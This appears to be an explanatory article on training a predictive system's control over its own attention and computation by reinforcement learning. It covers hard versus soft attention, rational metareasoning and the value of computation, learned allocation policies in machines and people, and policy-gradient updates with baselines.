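# Learning what to compute: training a predictive system's control of its own attention by reinforcement

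## What does it mean for a system to control its own computation?

A predictive system is a program trained mainly to predict data, such as an image classifier, a patient-risk model or a language model. It usually receives more data than it can examine closely, so in most systems the designer decides in advance what the system processes, for how long, and what it keeps in memory. Alternatively, the designer can give the system extra outputs that control these choices and train those outputs by reward, much as a programmer would train a game-playing program to pick its moves. Researchers have worked on this idea in image recognition for more than a decade, and they now apply it to language models as well.

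### Prediction and its costs

To train a predictor, a training program repeatedly compares the system's guesses with the data and corrects the system. The loss is the mismatch between guess and data, expressed as a single number. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, the safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the example of GPT-3, a language model that guesses the next word of a text from the words before it. The text already exists, so the program can check each guess against the actual next word. The program usually makes the correction by gradient descent, which shifts each of the network's internal numbers (its weights) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It finds that direction by backpropagation, which works backwards through the calculation that produced the guess. Backpropagation requires a calculation in which a small change to a weight produces a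 small change in the loss.

Every guess also takes processing. *Recurrent Models of Visual Attention* (Mnih, Heess and colleagues, 2014) points out that the work of a convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so an image twice as wide and twice as high takes four times as much. Language models typically send every token (a word or piece of a word) through the same stack of layers, however easy or hard the text, as *Dr.LLM* (2025) describes. *Looped World Models* (2026) illustrates the difference in difficulty with systems that predict how a scene will change, which need very little processing for an object in free flight and much more for a collision between several bodies. *Adaptive Computation Modules* (2023) rightly calls it a hypothesis that inputs differ in this way, and where the hypothesis is false, treating every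 input alike wastes no processing.

An allocation divides a limited resource among possible computations. A fixed rule is an allocation method that the designer sets and reward never changes. The simplest fixed rule gives every computation an equal share, but a fixed rule can also respond to the input. In an early-exit network, an input leaves at the first exit point where the classifier's confidence passes a threshold. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) attributes the appeal of such schemes to their simplicity, since engineers can train the classifiers without considering the routing. *Surprisal-Triggered Conditional Computation with Neural Networks* (2020) follows a "most surprising first" principle, using a larger network when a small one predicts its input badly. Both schemes treat easy and hard inputs differently, but the rule that sorts the inputs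 stays as the designer set it, even if it suits the task poorly.

### One predictor, four streams

Suppose a system has to forecast the next value of four streams of numbers at every step, but has only enough processing to read one of them. Stream A repeats a fixed cycle of values, stream B drifts slowly, stream C is pure noise, and stream D stays flat for long periods between jumps to new levels. At each step, the system outputs a forecast for all four streams and chooses which one to read next.

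The forecast is an ordinary output. Training runs on recorded data, so the training program has all four true values even though the system read only one. If the forecast for B was 4 and the true value was 7, the correction raises the forecast.

The choice is a control output, meaning that it changes what the system computes, attends to, stores or learns from, and does not directly change its answer. Choosing D at step 10 does not affect the forecast at step 10, but it gives the system a fresh reading of D at step 11, which improves its forecast of D for as long as the new level holds. The recording does not include correct choices to compare with the system's. Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes this gap in general terms. A predictor can always improve a guess by moving it towards what actually happened, but a learner that acts sees only the result of the action it took,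 and often cannot tell which of many earlier actions produced that result. In the four-stream case, one could replay the recording with a different choice to see what would have happened, but every alternative requires another run.

Fixed rules do badly here. "Equal shares" gives a quarter of all readings to A, which needs none once the system has learned the cycle, and another quarter to C, where no reading ever helps. "Most surprising first" is worse because C never stops being surprising and so takes nearly all the readings. Statisticians who monitor many streams for a sudden change have better rules. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) covers one that keeps a running measure of the evidence for a change in the current stream and moves to the next stream when that measure falls to zero. The survey also reports that a simple sampling policy can be optimal in the limit when one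 statistical model fits all the streams. A learned method has little to add in that situation, but the four streams above have almost nothing in common.

A control policy is the learned mapping from the system's current state to its control outputs. In this example, a good policy would read A until the system has learned the cycle, check B occasionally, return to D at intervals, and ignore C. In effect, it would choose each computation by its value of computation, which is how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus a penalty for the resources it uses.

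Two working systems come close to the example. In *Hard Attention Control By Mutual Information Maximization*, Sahni and Isbell (2021) built an agent that sees a simulated world of moving objects only through a small window. A memory map predicts the rest of the scene and learns from its errors inside the window. A separate "glimpse agent" chooses where the window goes next. Its reward is the size of the map's error there, so it has to predict where the map is probably wrong before looking. The glimpse agent's policy is learned, but because it is rewarded for finding errors, a patch of pure noise would presumably attract it, just as stream C attracts the fixed rule.

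*Dynamic Measurement Scheduling for Event Forecasting Using Deep RL* (Chang, Mai and Goldenberg, 2019) uses a reward that avoids the trap. A forecaster estimates the risk that a patient in intensive care will die, and a second network picks measurements one at a time until it picks "stop". The reward for each measurement is how far it moves the forecast towards the patient's actual outcome, minus a penalty for taking the measurement. A measurement that carries no information therefore has a negative reward on average. Using past hospital records, Chang and colleagues estimate that their policies could cut measurements by 31 percent, or raise predictive gain threefold, compared with physicians. No ward has yet followed the schedule.

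### Reward, policy and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system to make choices by scoring their outcomes when nobody can write down the right choice. The score is called the reward. The policy is the part of the system that turns the current situation into a choice. In modern systems, it is usually a neural network that produces a probability for each option.

The policy is trained by trial and error. In the four-stream example, it might begin by giving each stream a probability of one quarter. The program draws a stream at random according to those probabilities, reads it, makes its forecasts, and repeats this until the run ends. It then receives a reward, which is higher when the total forecast error is smaller. In some runs the program happens to read D soon after a jump, and those runs tend to earn higher rewards. Training, usually by a policy gradient method, then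 makes the choices in the better runs slightly more probable in similar situations and the choices in the worse runs slightly less probable. A single run is weak evidence about any particular choice, because a good result may be due more to luck, but the luck averages out over thousands of runs. The draws need to be random because a system that always read the same stream would never find out whether reading the others would improve its forecasts.

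Mnih and colleagues combined both kinds of training in one network. Their image classifier processes a picture through a small movable patch and produces two outputs at each step, the next location for the patch and an answer. Every training image has a known correct label, so they train the answer by ordinary correction. But nobody knows the best sequence of places to look, so they train the location by reward alone. The reward is 1 if the final label is right and 0 if it is wrong.

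The boundary between prediction and reinforcement learning is partly a matter of definition. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) treats a problem as reinforcement learning when the system's outputs can causally affect the future stream. A system that chooses between streams does not alter them, but it does alter which part of them it receives. From the learner's side, the consequence is the same, because its current output affects its later input.

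### What a control output can set

Gwern Branwen sorts these internal choices by level in his essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A network can act on its own computation, its training, the selection of its data, its design, or the outside world. He uses the list to argue that tools will tend to become agents, but it is useful whether or not one accepts that conclusion. Two of the levels are outside the subject here, because a search over network designs generally takes place before the finished system runs, and an action in the outside world does not allocate computation. The other three levels divide into five kinds of control output.

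Some control outputs set where or when the system looks. The standard example of controlling where to look is a movable patch. In one experiment by Mnih and colleagues, an 8-by-8 patch covers 64 of the 784 pixels in a 28-by-28 image, or about 8 percent. *Information-Driven Adaptive Sensing Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a sensor that controls when to look, with a tight energy budget and 96 possible measurement slots a day. Its policy sets how many slots to sleep through before the next measurement, and a prediction model fills in the skipped measurements.

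Other systems control which parts of the network run. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Some researchers have treated expert selection as a policy and trained it by reinforcement. More often, according to *Surprisal-Triggered Conditional Computation with Neural Networks*, they replace the discrete choice with a smooth approximation during training to avoid the difficulties of reinforcement learning. The survey *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025) describes a variant with "null experts", which do no computation, so the router can skip computation for a token by sending it to one.

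A control output can also set how long to continue. In *Experience-Driven Dynamic Exits for LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the system measures its confidence and uncertainty about the next token as it passes through the layers. An agent that has learned from a store of past runs takes these measurements as input and chooses the layer at which to stop, whereas a confidence threshold would compare such a measurement with a constant.

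A system with memory must choose what to store or retrieve. Branwen points to networks that can write to and read from an external memory. Picking one memory slot is a discrete choice, so the designers must either find a way to backpropagate through that choice or train it by reinforcement.

The last kind of control determines what the system learns from. A policy may pick one batch of training examples out of several or, in a case Branwen cites, query a search engine for the videos that will most help a classifier. A bad choice of training data changes the weights and so affects every later answer, whereas a badly placed glimpse spoils only one.

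### Three things called attention

Much confusion in this area comes from the word "attention", which has at least three meanings.

In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, attention is a soft weighting. For each token, the network computes a weight for the other tokens available to it and takes a weighted average of their contents. Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, call this a dynamic control of the flow of information, on top of the static control that the network's weights provide. Attention weights do control the flow of information, but they don't change how much computation the network does. A token with an attention weight of 0.001 takes as much computation to process as a token with a weight of 0.9. The weighting is also a smooth part of the calculation that leads to the answer. *Describing Multimedia Content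 using Attention-based Encoder–Decoder Networks* (2015) describes a model with soft attention as one large differentiable function, so ordinary backpropagation trains all of it. Soft attention is therefore not a control output in the sense used here.

In hard attention, the system's control output is a discrete choice to process one location and skip the others. *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (2015) argues that only hard attention can save computation, because soft attention examines every location. Hard attention is more difficult to train, however, because a discrete choice doesn't change gradually with the weights, so backpropagation through it gives no information about how to choose better. *Show, Attend and Tell* (2015) tried both kinds in an image-captioning model. The soft version blends all the image locations for each word, while the hard version samples one. Training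 the hard version amounts to reinforcement learning with a reward that rises with the probability the model gives to the correct caption.

In people, attention means the selective processing of some stimuli over others. Eye movements look the most like a control output. The eye fixates one place at a time, and Mnih and colleagues cite evidence that where it fixates depends strongly on the task. Fixation also depends on low-level features such as contrast, which resembles a fixed rule. It is less certain how attention is controlled inside the brain. Byrnes proposes in *Is RL involved in sensory processing?* that prediction error trains low-level perception, and that top-down attention helps set how much each error counts. Attention schema theory, the starting point for Liu and colleagues, holds that the brain builds a model of its own attention and uses it for control. Human attention probably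 includes something that works like a control output, but nobody can isolate that output and see how it was learned. Human studies can therefore test particular claims about learned allocation, but they cannot settle how a given network works.

Several designs are borderline cases. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), the network picks which tokens pass through the main computations of a given layer. This choice is a control output, although the number of tokens is fixed. *Dr.LLM* trains small routers to choose among a language model's layers, but they learn from about 4,000 examples of good paths worked out beforehand, so choosing becomes a prediction problem. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) has a learned gate that controls how many times the same block of layers repeats. All three have control outputs, but they are borderline because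 they are trained without reward. The agents of Liu and colleagues do learn by reward, but they are borderline because of what they control. One part of the network produces a mask of ones and zeros that switches off individual attention scores. The mask changes what the agent attends to, but the network has already computed the scores, so it saves no work on them.

A learned control output can end up close to a fixed rule. In *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning taught a small reasoning model to exit its layers early, and average layer use fell from 98 percent to about 95. Most of that reduction came from consistently skipping the last layer. The model exited earlier only on some easy tokens, such as the "-talk" in "walkie-talkie".

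## What is the best use of limited computation, and why can it not simply be calculated?

To judge a control policy, we need to know what the best possible policy would do. The usual answer comes from rational metareasoning, a theory that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It holds that a system should do a computation only if its value of computation is positive, and should otherwise stop and act. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea back to 1968, when Matheson applied information value theory to computation and I. J. Good independently proposed controlling a chess program's search in this way. But working out the best policy often takes more computation than the policy would save.

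### What a computation is worth

Suppose a system must choose between two options. The safe option gives a reward of 0.5. The risky option gives 0.9 or 0 with equal chance, and one computation would reveal which. Without computing, the system should take the safe option, because the risky one gives only 0.45 on average. If it computes first, half the time it finds 0.9 and takes the risky option, and half the time it finds 0 and takes the safe option. Its expected reward rises to 0.7, so the computation is worth doing if the penalty for the resources it uses is below 0.2.

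In symbols, the value of a single computation is:

VOC(c, b) = expected U(b′) − U(b) − cost(c)

Here b is the system's current belief about its options, c is the computation, and b′ is the system's belief afterwards. U is the expected payoff of the option that looks best under a given belief. In the example, U(b) is 0.5 and the expected U(b′) is 0.7. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) credits Russell and Wefald with a fuller definition: the improvement from doing the computation and then continuing in the best possible way, minus the cost of the whole sequence. The two definitions agree when there is only one computation to do.

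A computation's value comes entirely from the chance that it will change the system's choice. If the risky option were worth 0.4 or 0, the computation would remove just as much uncertainty, but it would be worth nothing because the system would take the safe option whatever it found. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) proves that a computation's value, before subtracting the resources it uses, can never be negative, because the system can always ignore the result.

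### Choosing computations as a decision process

Most systems have many computations to choose from, and the result of one affects which they should do next. Hay and colleagues treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a series of choices under uncertainty. For a robot, the states might be locations and the actions might be movements. In metareasoning, the states are beliefs, the actions are computations, and one extra action stops the process. Each computation updates the belief and subtracts a fixed penalty from the total reward. Stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the option that looks best at that point. For every possible belief, the optimal control policy picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

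Hay and colleagues prove that the optimal policy for choosing computations performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the penalty per computation. If knowing everything would improve a decision by 0.2, and each computation carries a penalty of 0.01, the best policy averages at most 20 computations. A single run can go on for longer. In one of their examples, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time. Equal numbers of simulated successes and failures leave the system as uncertain as when it began, so it should continue if the penalty is small enough.

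The description also assumes that computing only changes the system's beliefs and uses resources. This is false for a robot, because the world keeps moving while it deliberates. *Learning Robot Metareasoning* (2026) treats the length of deliberation as an action and values it by the rewards that follow. *When to Plan* (2026) uses a learned policy to choose between a fast reactive controller and a slower planner, with a penalty for planning time.

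### Why looking one step ahead is not enough

A common shortcut is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last one before the system acts, but this fails even in a small problem. Suppose the safe option is again worth 0.5, but the risky option is now the sum of two unknown parts, each worth 0 or 0.3 with equal chance. A separate computation reveals each part.

A system must choose between a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky option with two parts, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 0.3. The risky option is worth 0.3 on average, so the system initially prefers the safe one. Learning that the first part is 0.3 raises that average to 0.45, and learning that it is 0 lowers it to 0.15. Neither result changes the choice, so the one-step rule assigns the computation no value and the system stops. But one time in four both parts are 0.3, and a system that has learned both can take 0.6 instead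 of 0.5. Learning both parts therefore adds 0.025 on average, before subtracting any penalty for computation. A sensible policy would skip the second computation whenever the first part was 0, so it would average one and a half computations. Starting is therefore worthwhile if the penalty per computation is less than about 0.017.

Callaway and colleagues describe a more practical problem with the same structure. An emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run slow weather simulations for one city at a time. Evacuating a city costs 1, while failing to evacuate a city that is badly damaged costs 20. The manager starts with a 10 percent chance of serious damage to each city, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and evacuation is the better choice. In their model, one reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5 percent and the expected cost of staying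 to 1, the same as evacuating. A second reassuring simulation lowers the expected cost to about 0.67. The one-step rule gives the first simulation no value, even though two together could prevent an unnecessary evacuation.

Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule would continue computing, so would the optimal policy, which means the rule may stop too early but never too late. The rule works well when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Russell and Wefald acknowledge in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the one-step assumption is "untenable in general", but their Othello program used it and soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine.

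The rule is still in use. *DeepJEPA* (2026) describes a system that predicts the results of possible actions and can refine each prediction up to four times. A "continue" output determines whether to refine the prediction again, and it is trained on the measured drop in error after each refinement. If a prediction improved only on the second refinement, the first would presumably appear not worth making.

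One-step reasoning also ignores the benefits of practice for a system that learns. In *The Value of Learning and Cognitive Control Allocation*, Masís, Musslick and Cohen (2021) simulated agents that chose six times between two tasks, only one of which they could improve at with practice. An agent that counted only immediate rewards chose the other task every time. An agent that also counted future rewards always chose the task it could improve at. This agent earned less at first but more in total, and by the end it needed less effort.

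### Deciding how to decide

The number of possible beliefs grows far too quickly to remedy this by looking all the way ahead. In another test problem from Callaway and colleagues, a planner faces a tree-shaped map in which every location hides a reward of +1 or −1, and it can reveal any of them by giving up some reward. Each location is either still hidden, known to be good or known to be bad, so a tree of height 3, with 15 locations, has about 14 million possible beliefs, while a tree of height 4, with 31 locations, has more than 600 trillion. Callaway and colleagues calculated the optimal policy for heights 2 and 3 but did not attempt it for larger trees, where it would have taken much longer than six hours.

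More general results also suggest that the best use of computation is hard to calculate. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* considers an agent with several problems to solve, each with an algorithm that can give a rough answer at any time and a better one later. Deciding how best to divide the agent's time among these algorithms is NP-complete, which means that every known method that solves all cases can become impractically slow as the problem grows. Another of the paper's problems is PSPACE-hard, and most computer scientists believe that such problems are harder still. These are worst-case results, so particular cases may be easy. But *Metareasoning in uncertain environments* (2024) notes that most recent studies use greedy or approximate solutions or consider only small problems.

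Even a feasible calculation uses time the system could have spent on the original problem. The system must decide how to divide its time between the problem and the choice of computations, and that decision takes time too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes this as an infinite regress of problems, each requiring more computation than the last. It also calls optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical" for a class of planning problems that computers can solve efficiently, because choosing what to compute takes appreciably more computation than the planning itself.

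One can end the regress by making some level so quick that nobody needs to ask whether it is worth doing. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (Horvitz and Breese, 1990) does this with a formula. Suppose that an answer is worth 1 − e^(−kt) after t seconds of computation, where k is the rate at which computation improves it, and that each second of delay reduces that value by c. The best time to stop is then −ln(c/k)/k. With k at 0.1 and c at 0.04, the system should compute for 9.16 seconds. If c doubles, the best time falls to 2.23 seconds. The paper's example allows 0.01 seconds for evaluating the formula, so there is little point in deliberating about whether to evaluate it.

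The formula only works if someone already knows k. A designer can guess it and build the guess into a fixed rule, or the system can estimate from experience how much its computations help. Either way, most of the metareasoning happens before the system faces the decision.

### Fixed rules as cheap approximations

A fixed rule usually replaces the value of computation with something easier to measure. One example is prioritised sweeping, a rule for programs that plan with a model of their world. The program estimates how good each situation is. When one estimate changes, the estimates for the situations that lead to it become out of date, and the program first updates those that are likely to change most. This takes much less work than updating every situation in turn. However, a large change in an estimate may not affect any decision, and the rule can waste updates on a part of the world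 that the program will never enter.

Under another rule, a learning program replays the stored experiences it predicted worst, so it spends less time on routine events and more on rare ones that it has not yet understood. This works well when the errors come from ignorance, because practice reduces them, but if they come from chance, the program keeps replaying noise, much as a system that follows "most surprising first" keeps reading stream C in the four-stream example.

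Designers of cognitive architectures, which are blueprints for a complete artificial mind, have combined several rules of this kind. *General Attention Mechanism for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Helgason, 2013) proposes a mechanism with three components. One ranks incoming data by relevance to the system's goals, another ranks it by novelty, and the third uses past experience to rank the processes that might handle it. Ranking by relevance should protect the system from interesting but useless data, while ranking by novelty should catch important events that no current goal anticipates. But novelty has the same weakness as surprise, and ranking by relevance can miss data whose relevance only becomes clear after more processing. Helgason's evaluation is analytical and conceptual, so it does not establish how much the design would gain over dividing computation equally.

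Information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty, is a better measure than surprise because it is zero for pure noise. Tuisov proves that information gain equals the one-step value of computation, ignoring the resources the computation uses, when the final task is to give probabilities scored by log loss, the standard training loss for language models. A rule based on information gain is therefore well founded for a system that only predicts, except that it doesn't look more than one step ahead.

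For other decisions, choosing computations by information gain can go badly wrong. Tuisov's proof uses two unknown yes-or-no facts with different stakes. The first is equally likely to be true or false, and a mistake about it leads to a loss of 0.002. The second has a 10 percent chance of being true, and a mistake about it leads to a loss of 1. Learning the first fact provides 1 bit of information but reduces the expected loss by only 0.001. Learning the second provides about 0.47 bits and reduces the expected loss by 0.1. An information rule would choose the first computation even though it is worth a hundredth as much, and the ratio can be made as extreme as one likes. Tuisov also proves that if the possible loss is bounded and depends only on the facts in question, a computation that provides very little information cannot be worth much. Information gain can therefore help to rule out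 useless computations, but it is unreliable for ranking the rest.

Many game-playing programs choose which moves to simulate with UCT, a rule borrowed from the wrong problem. UCT comes from the theory of slot machines, where every play can lose real money and a player has good reason to avoid a machine that looks poor. A simulation usually takes the same amount of computation whichever move it tests. Hay and colleagues therefore argue that UCT looks too rarely at moves with low current estimates, and they point out that it has no way to decide when to stop. They changed a Go program so that it chose simulations of its first move by their estimated value, stopped when no simulation was valuable enough to justify its computation, and saved the unused simulations for later turns. On a small board with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 percent of its games against the original.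 The new rule was also largely fixed, although the researchers determined by experiment how valuable a simulation had to be.

Rules that score each option separately and examine the one with the highest score have a deeper limit, because the right choice between two options can depend on a third. Hay and colleagues consider three options. The first is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, and the third has a known value. Examining either uncertain option reduces the final payoff by 0.2. If the known value is very low, the system should examine the first option, but if it is about 1, the system should start with the second. The two uncertain options are the same in both cases, so separate scores for them could not give the right order in both.

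### Learning an approximation

Callaway and colleagues developed Bayesian metalevel policy search, a method that learns a rule for choosing computations. It starts with two quantities that are much easier to calculate than the full value of computation. The one-step value is usually too low, and the value of perfect information is too high because it assumes that the system could learn everything. The improvement from a good sequence of computations should lie between them. Because perfect information about the whole problem can be a very loose upper limit, the method also uses a third quantity, the value of knowing everything relevant to one particular computation.

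The method estimates the value of each computation as a weighted average of these three quantities, minus a weighted cost. In the two-part example above, the one-step value is 0 and the value of perfect information is 0.025, so any weight on perfect information gives the first computation some value. Training only has to choose three free numbers to set the weights. The program tries a set of weights on many simulated problems, records the average payoff after costs, and uses the results to choose the next set.

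Callaway and colleagues first tested the method on deciding when to stop computing. An agent had to predict one of two outcomes, gaining 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. It could first perform up to 29 computations, each of which provided a piece of evidence but subtracted a penalty from its reward. The learned policy came within 5.2 percent of the optimal policy at every penalty level, and averaged 20 percent better than the one-step rule. In a separate analysis, they calculated the true value of computation and checked which simpler quantities predicted it. At a penalty of 0.001 per computation, the value of perfect information had the larger weight, while at 0.1 the one-step value alone was enough. Looking ahead therefore matters mainly when the penalty is low, because an agent facing a high penalty will rarely perform a second computation.

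The second test was a choice among two to five options with unknown chances of success, and the third was the tree-shaped map. For comparison, they included Hay and colleagues' "blinkered" policy, which they adapted for the tree. This policy plans many computations ahead, on the assumption that they will all concern the same option.

| Method | Choosing among options | Planning in a tree |
|---|---|---|
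| Optimal policy | 0.660 | too slow beyond height 3 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | no result |
| As much computation as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

The scores are average payoffs minus compute costs, and the tree scores are per step of the plan. On trees small enough for an exact comparison, the learned policy reached 98.4 percent of the optimal score.

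The deep reinforcement learning result matters most for systems that learn to allocate their own computation. A standard network trained on more than 200,000 simulated problems did worse than the simple one-step rule. The successful method used about 10,000 problems per round of training data, spread over ten sets of weights, but it also used quantities that its designers had derived from the theory. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can learn to combine well-chosen estimates of value, but much weaker evidence that reward alone will teach a network to allocate computation. The method also needs an exact model of how each computation will change the system's beliefs, and calculating the exact value of perfect information takes time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

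In the tornado problem, Callaway and colleagues also included the time spent choosing simulations. The manager had 24 hours to run simulations for 10 or 30 cities, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing a simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Even when they assumed it took 3.6 seconds, the manager ran at most one fewer simulation, and the learned policy did better than dividing simulations equally among the cities at every simulation length they tried. The scenario is hypothetical, and the comparison leaves out training time. Still, it shows that metareasoning is most likely to help when each computation takes a long time and the system can reuse the same policy many times.

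### How people learn to allocate thought

People face the same problem, and some psychologists believe they solve it by reinforcement learning. *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control* (Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues, 2018) proposes that people learn to predict how valuable it will be to concentrate more or less hard in a given situation. In one of the tasks modelled, people name the colour of a printed word while ignoring the word itself. The model explained results from five earlier experiments on attention and distraction better than two simpler accounts, one based on learned associations and the other on repeating whatever had just worked.

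It is hard to observe which thoughts people choose, so researchers have designed on-screen tasks that make some of the thinking visible. *How do people learn how to plan?* (Jain, Gupta et al., 2019) analysed 39 people who each solved 31 route-planning problems. Participants could click on a location to reveal the gain or loss hidden there. Each click took away one point and stood for one step of planning. The best strategy was to inspect the ends of the routes first, which most people find counter-intuitive.

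Jain and colleagues compared several models of how people improved. In the Learned Value of Computation model, a person learns to predict the value of each possible click, and of stopping, from 56 features of the situation. In another, the person learns to choose among 38 ready-made strategies, and in a third, a policy gradient directly adjusts how the person chooses clicks. The Learned Value of Computation model closely matched the average learning curve, but it kept planning long after people would have stopped. It discovered the best strategy in only 11.8 percent of cases, against 54 percent for people, often because it learned to look at the ends of the routes but then kept looking elsewhere.

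One possible explanation was that people were avoiding mental effort as well as the price of the clicks. Adding a penalty for mental effort did not improve the model's predictions. Jain and colleagues had more success with a separate stopping decision, in which a person first asks whether the best route found so far is good enough and only then considers what to inspect next. This raised the share of cases in which the model improved on its initial strategy from 69 percent to about 85 percent, compared with 97 percent for people. Together, the model's four versions best fit 20 of the 39 learning curves, although having four versions gave it an advantage over rivals with one. Only five participants began badly and then improved substantially, so the evidence about how people discover a better strategy is limited.

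A larger experiment did not support the separate stopping decision. In *Have I done enough planning or should I plan more?*, He, Jain and Lieder (2022) recruited 208 people and varied both the stakes and the number of points charged per click. When the stakes were high, people learned to plan more, averaging about 5.6 clicks per problem at either charge. When the stakes were low, they learned to plan less, averaging 2.59 clicks when each took 1 point and 0.64 when each took 5. People evidently do adjust how much they think to its benefits and drawbacks. However, the researchers excluded 15 people who never clicked, which may well have been the best policy when the stakes were low and the charge was high.

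Policy-gradient models best fit the behavior of 137 of the remaining 193 people, ahead of models that learn the value of each computation. The two studies are not directly comparable, because He and colleagues fitted their models only to the number of clicks, whereas Jain and colleagues also looked at scores and strategies. A model could predict how much people plan without explaining what they choose to think about. In the fitted models, people who learned to plan more instead of less when both stakes and click prices were low had an average learning rate of 0.025, compared with 0.006 for those who adapted well. He and colleagues suggest that the fast learners overreacted to each result and swung between too much planning and too little, though they found this difference in learning rates in only one of the four conditions.

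## How is a control output trained by reinforcement?

Policy-gradient models best fitted the data from most of He and colleagues' participants. These models come from machine learning, where policy-gradient methods are used to train control outputs. A system trained this way learns slowly about options it rarely tries. It also learns only what the designer chose to reward, and several obvious rewards teach it to attend to the wrong things.

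### The gradient gap

Suppose a system has two forecasters, A and B, but only enough processing power to run one at each step. If it runs A, the true value shows how to correct A's forecast, but not whether B would have done better.

Demski calls this difference the "gradient gap" in *The Credit Assignment Problem*. He argues that a system learning to act must get its direction of improvement from something that already has one, usually a second predictor that learns to estimate how much reward will follow. He accepts that policy gradient methods can work without that predictor, but their updates are much noisier. They also seem to need the system to return to similar situations repeatedly so that the noise averages out. A training program can easily arrange this by replaying recorded data, but it is harder for a system that learns from a single continuous stream of experience.

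### Deriving the update

Suppose that running A earns an average reward of 0.5 and running B earns 0.2, after subtracting a penalty for each unit of computation used. For example, A might improve the final decision by 0.8 and use three units, while B improves it by 0.3 and uses one. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit, the net rewards are 0.5 and 0.2. If the penalty is above 0.25 per unit, B becomes the better choice.

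The penalty on computing time therefore determines what the policy learns, and there is often no principled way to set it. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced a method for learning when to stop computing, suggests that the penalty could be set in a principled way if errors and computing time had a common unit, such as money. That design needs a penalty, because without one the network tends to compute for as long as it can, which postpones its predictions and the errors that come with them.

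The simplest possible control policy has one adjustable number, θ. The system chooses A with probability p, where

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0, p is 0.5. The average reward is

J = 0.5p + 0.2(1 − p)

A small increase in θ raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the slope of the average reward is

dJ/dθ = p(1 − p) × (0.5 − 0.2)

At θ = 0, the slope is 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.075. It is positive, so training should raise θ and make A more likely.

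The system cannot calculate the slope this way because the calculation requires both average rewards, which the system does not have. It can instead estimate the slope from one choice at a time by multiplying the reward it received by the slope of the log probability of that choice, which is 1 − p for A and −p for B. The logarithm compensates for frequency by making each adjustment smaller for an option that the system chooses often.

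At θ = 0, choosing A produces an estimate of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and choosing B produces 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.10. The two choices are equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.075, which equals the true slope. But the estimate from B has the wrong sign. Following it makes B more likely, although B is the worse option, because B's reward is positive.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, a typical reward, from the reward received. With a baseline of 0.35, A's reward is 0.15 above it and B's is 0.15 below it. Choosing A now gives an estimate of 0.15 × 0.5 = +0.075, and choosing B gives −0.15 × (−0.5) = +0.075, both equal to the true slope. The baseline b leaves the average estimate unchanged because its contribution to the average is −b × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p], which is zero. This works as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the choice being evaluated. *Differentiable Bandit Exploration*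 (2020) uses this condition to prove the same result for longer sequences of choices. Real rewards also vary from one step to the next, so a baseline usually reduces the noise without removing it.

In a neural network, θ is an output that depends on the current state, and backpropagation carries the update from θ back to the weights, so the network can learn to run forecaster A in some situations and B in others. Training also corrects the forecaster that ran toward the true value, as usual. In a language model, the control outputs may be tokens in the same sequence as the answer, so designers sometimes use separate losses for the control tokens and the answer.

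### Starvation and exploration

The slope shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. At p = 0.99 it is 0.0099 × 0.3, or about 0.003, which is one twenty-fifth of its starting value. This is harmless when A is the better option. But the slope is just as small at p = 0.01, when the system almost always runs B and should switch to A. At a learning rate of 1, following the average slope takes about 360 steps to raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with about 16 steps from 0.25.

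Learning is also irregular, which the average does not show. At p = 0.01, the system runs A once in a hundred steps on average. If the baseline is the policy's average reward, about 99 percent of the expected update comes from those rare steps, and a few unlucky results can cancel it. In the extreme case, called starvation, the system chooses a computation too rarely to learn whether it is useful. Starvation is worse when the computation itself has to learn. If A trains only when it runs, a starved A keeps forecasting badly, and avoiding it is then the correct policy. For this reason, networks that route their inputs among many experts commonly use load balancing.

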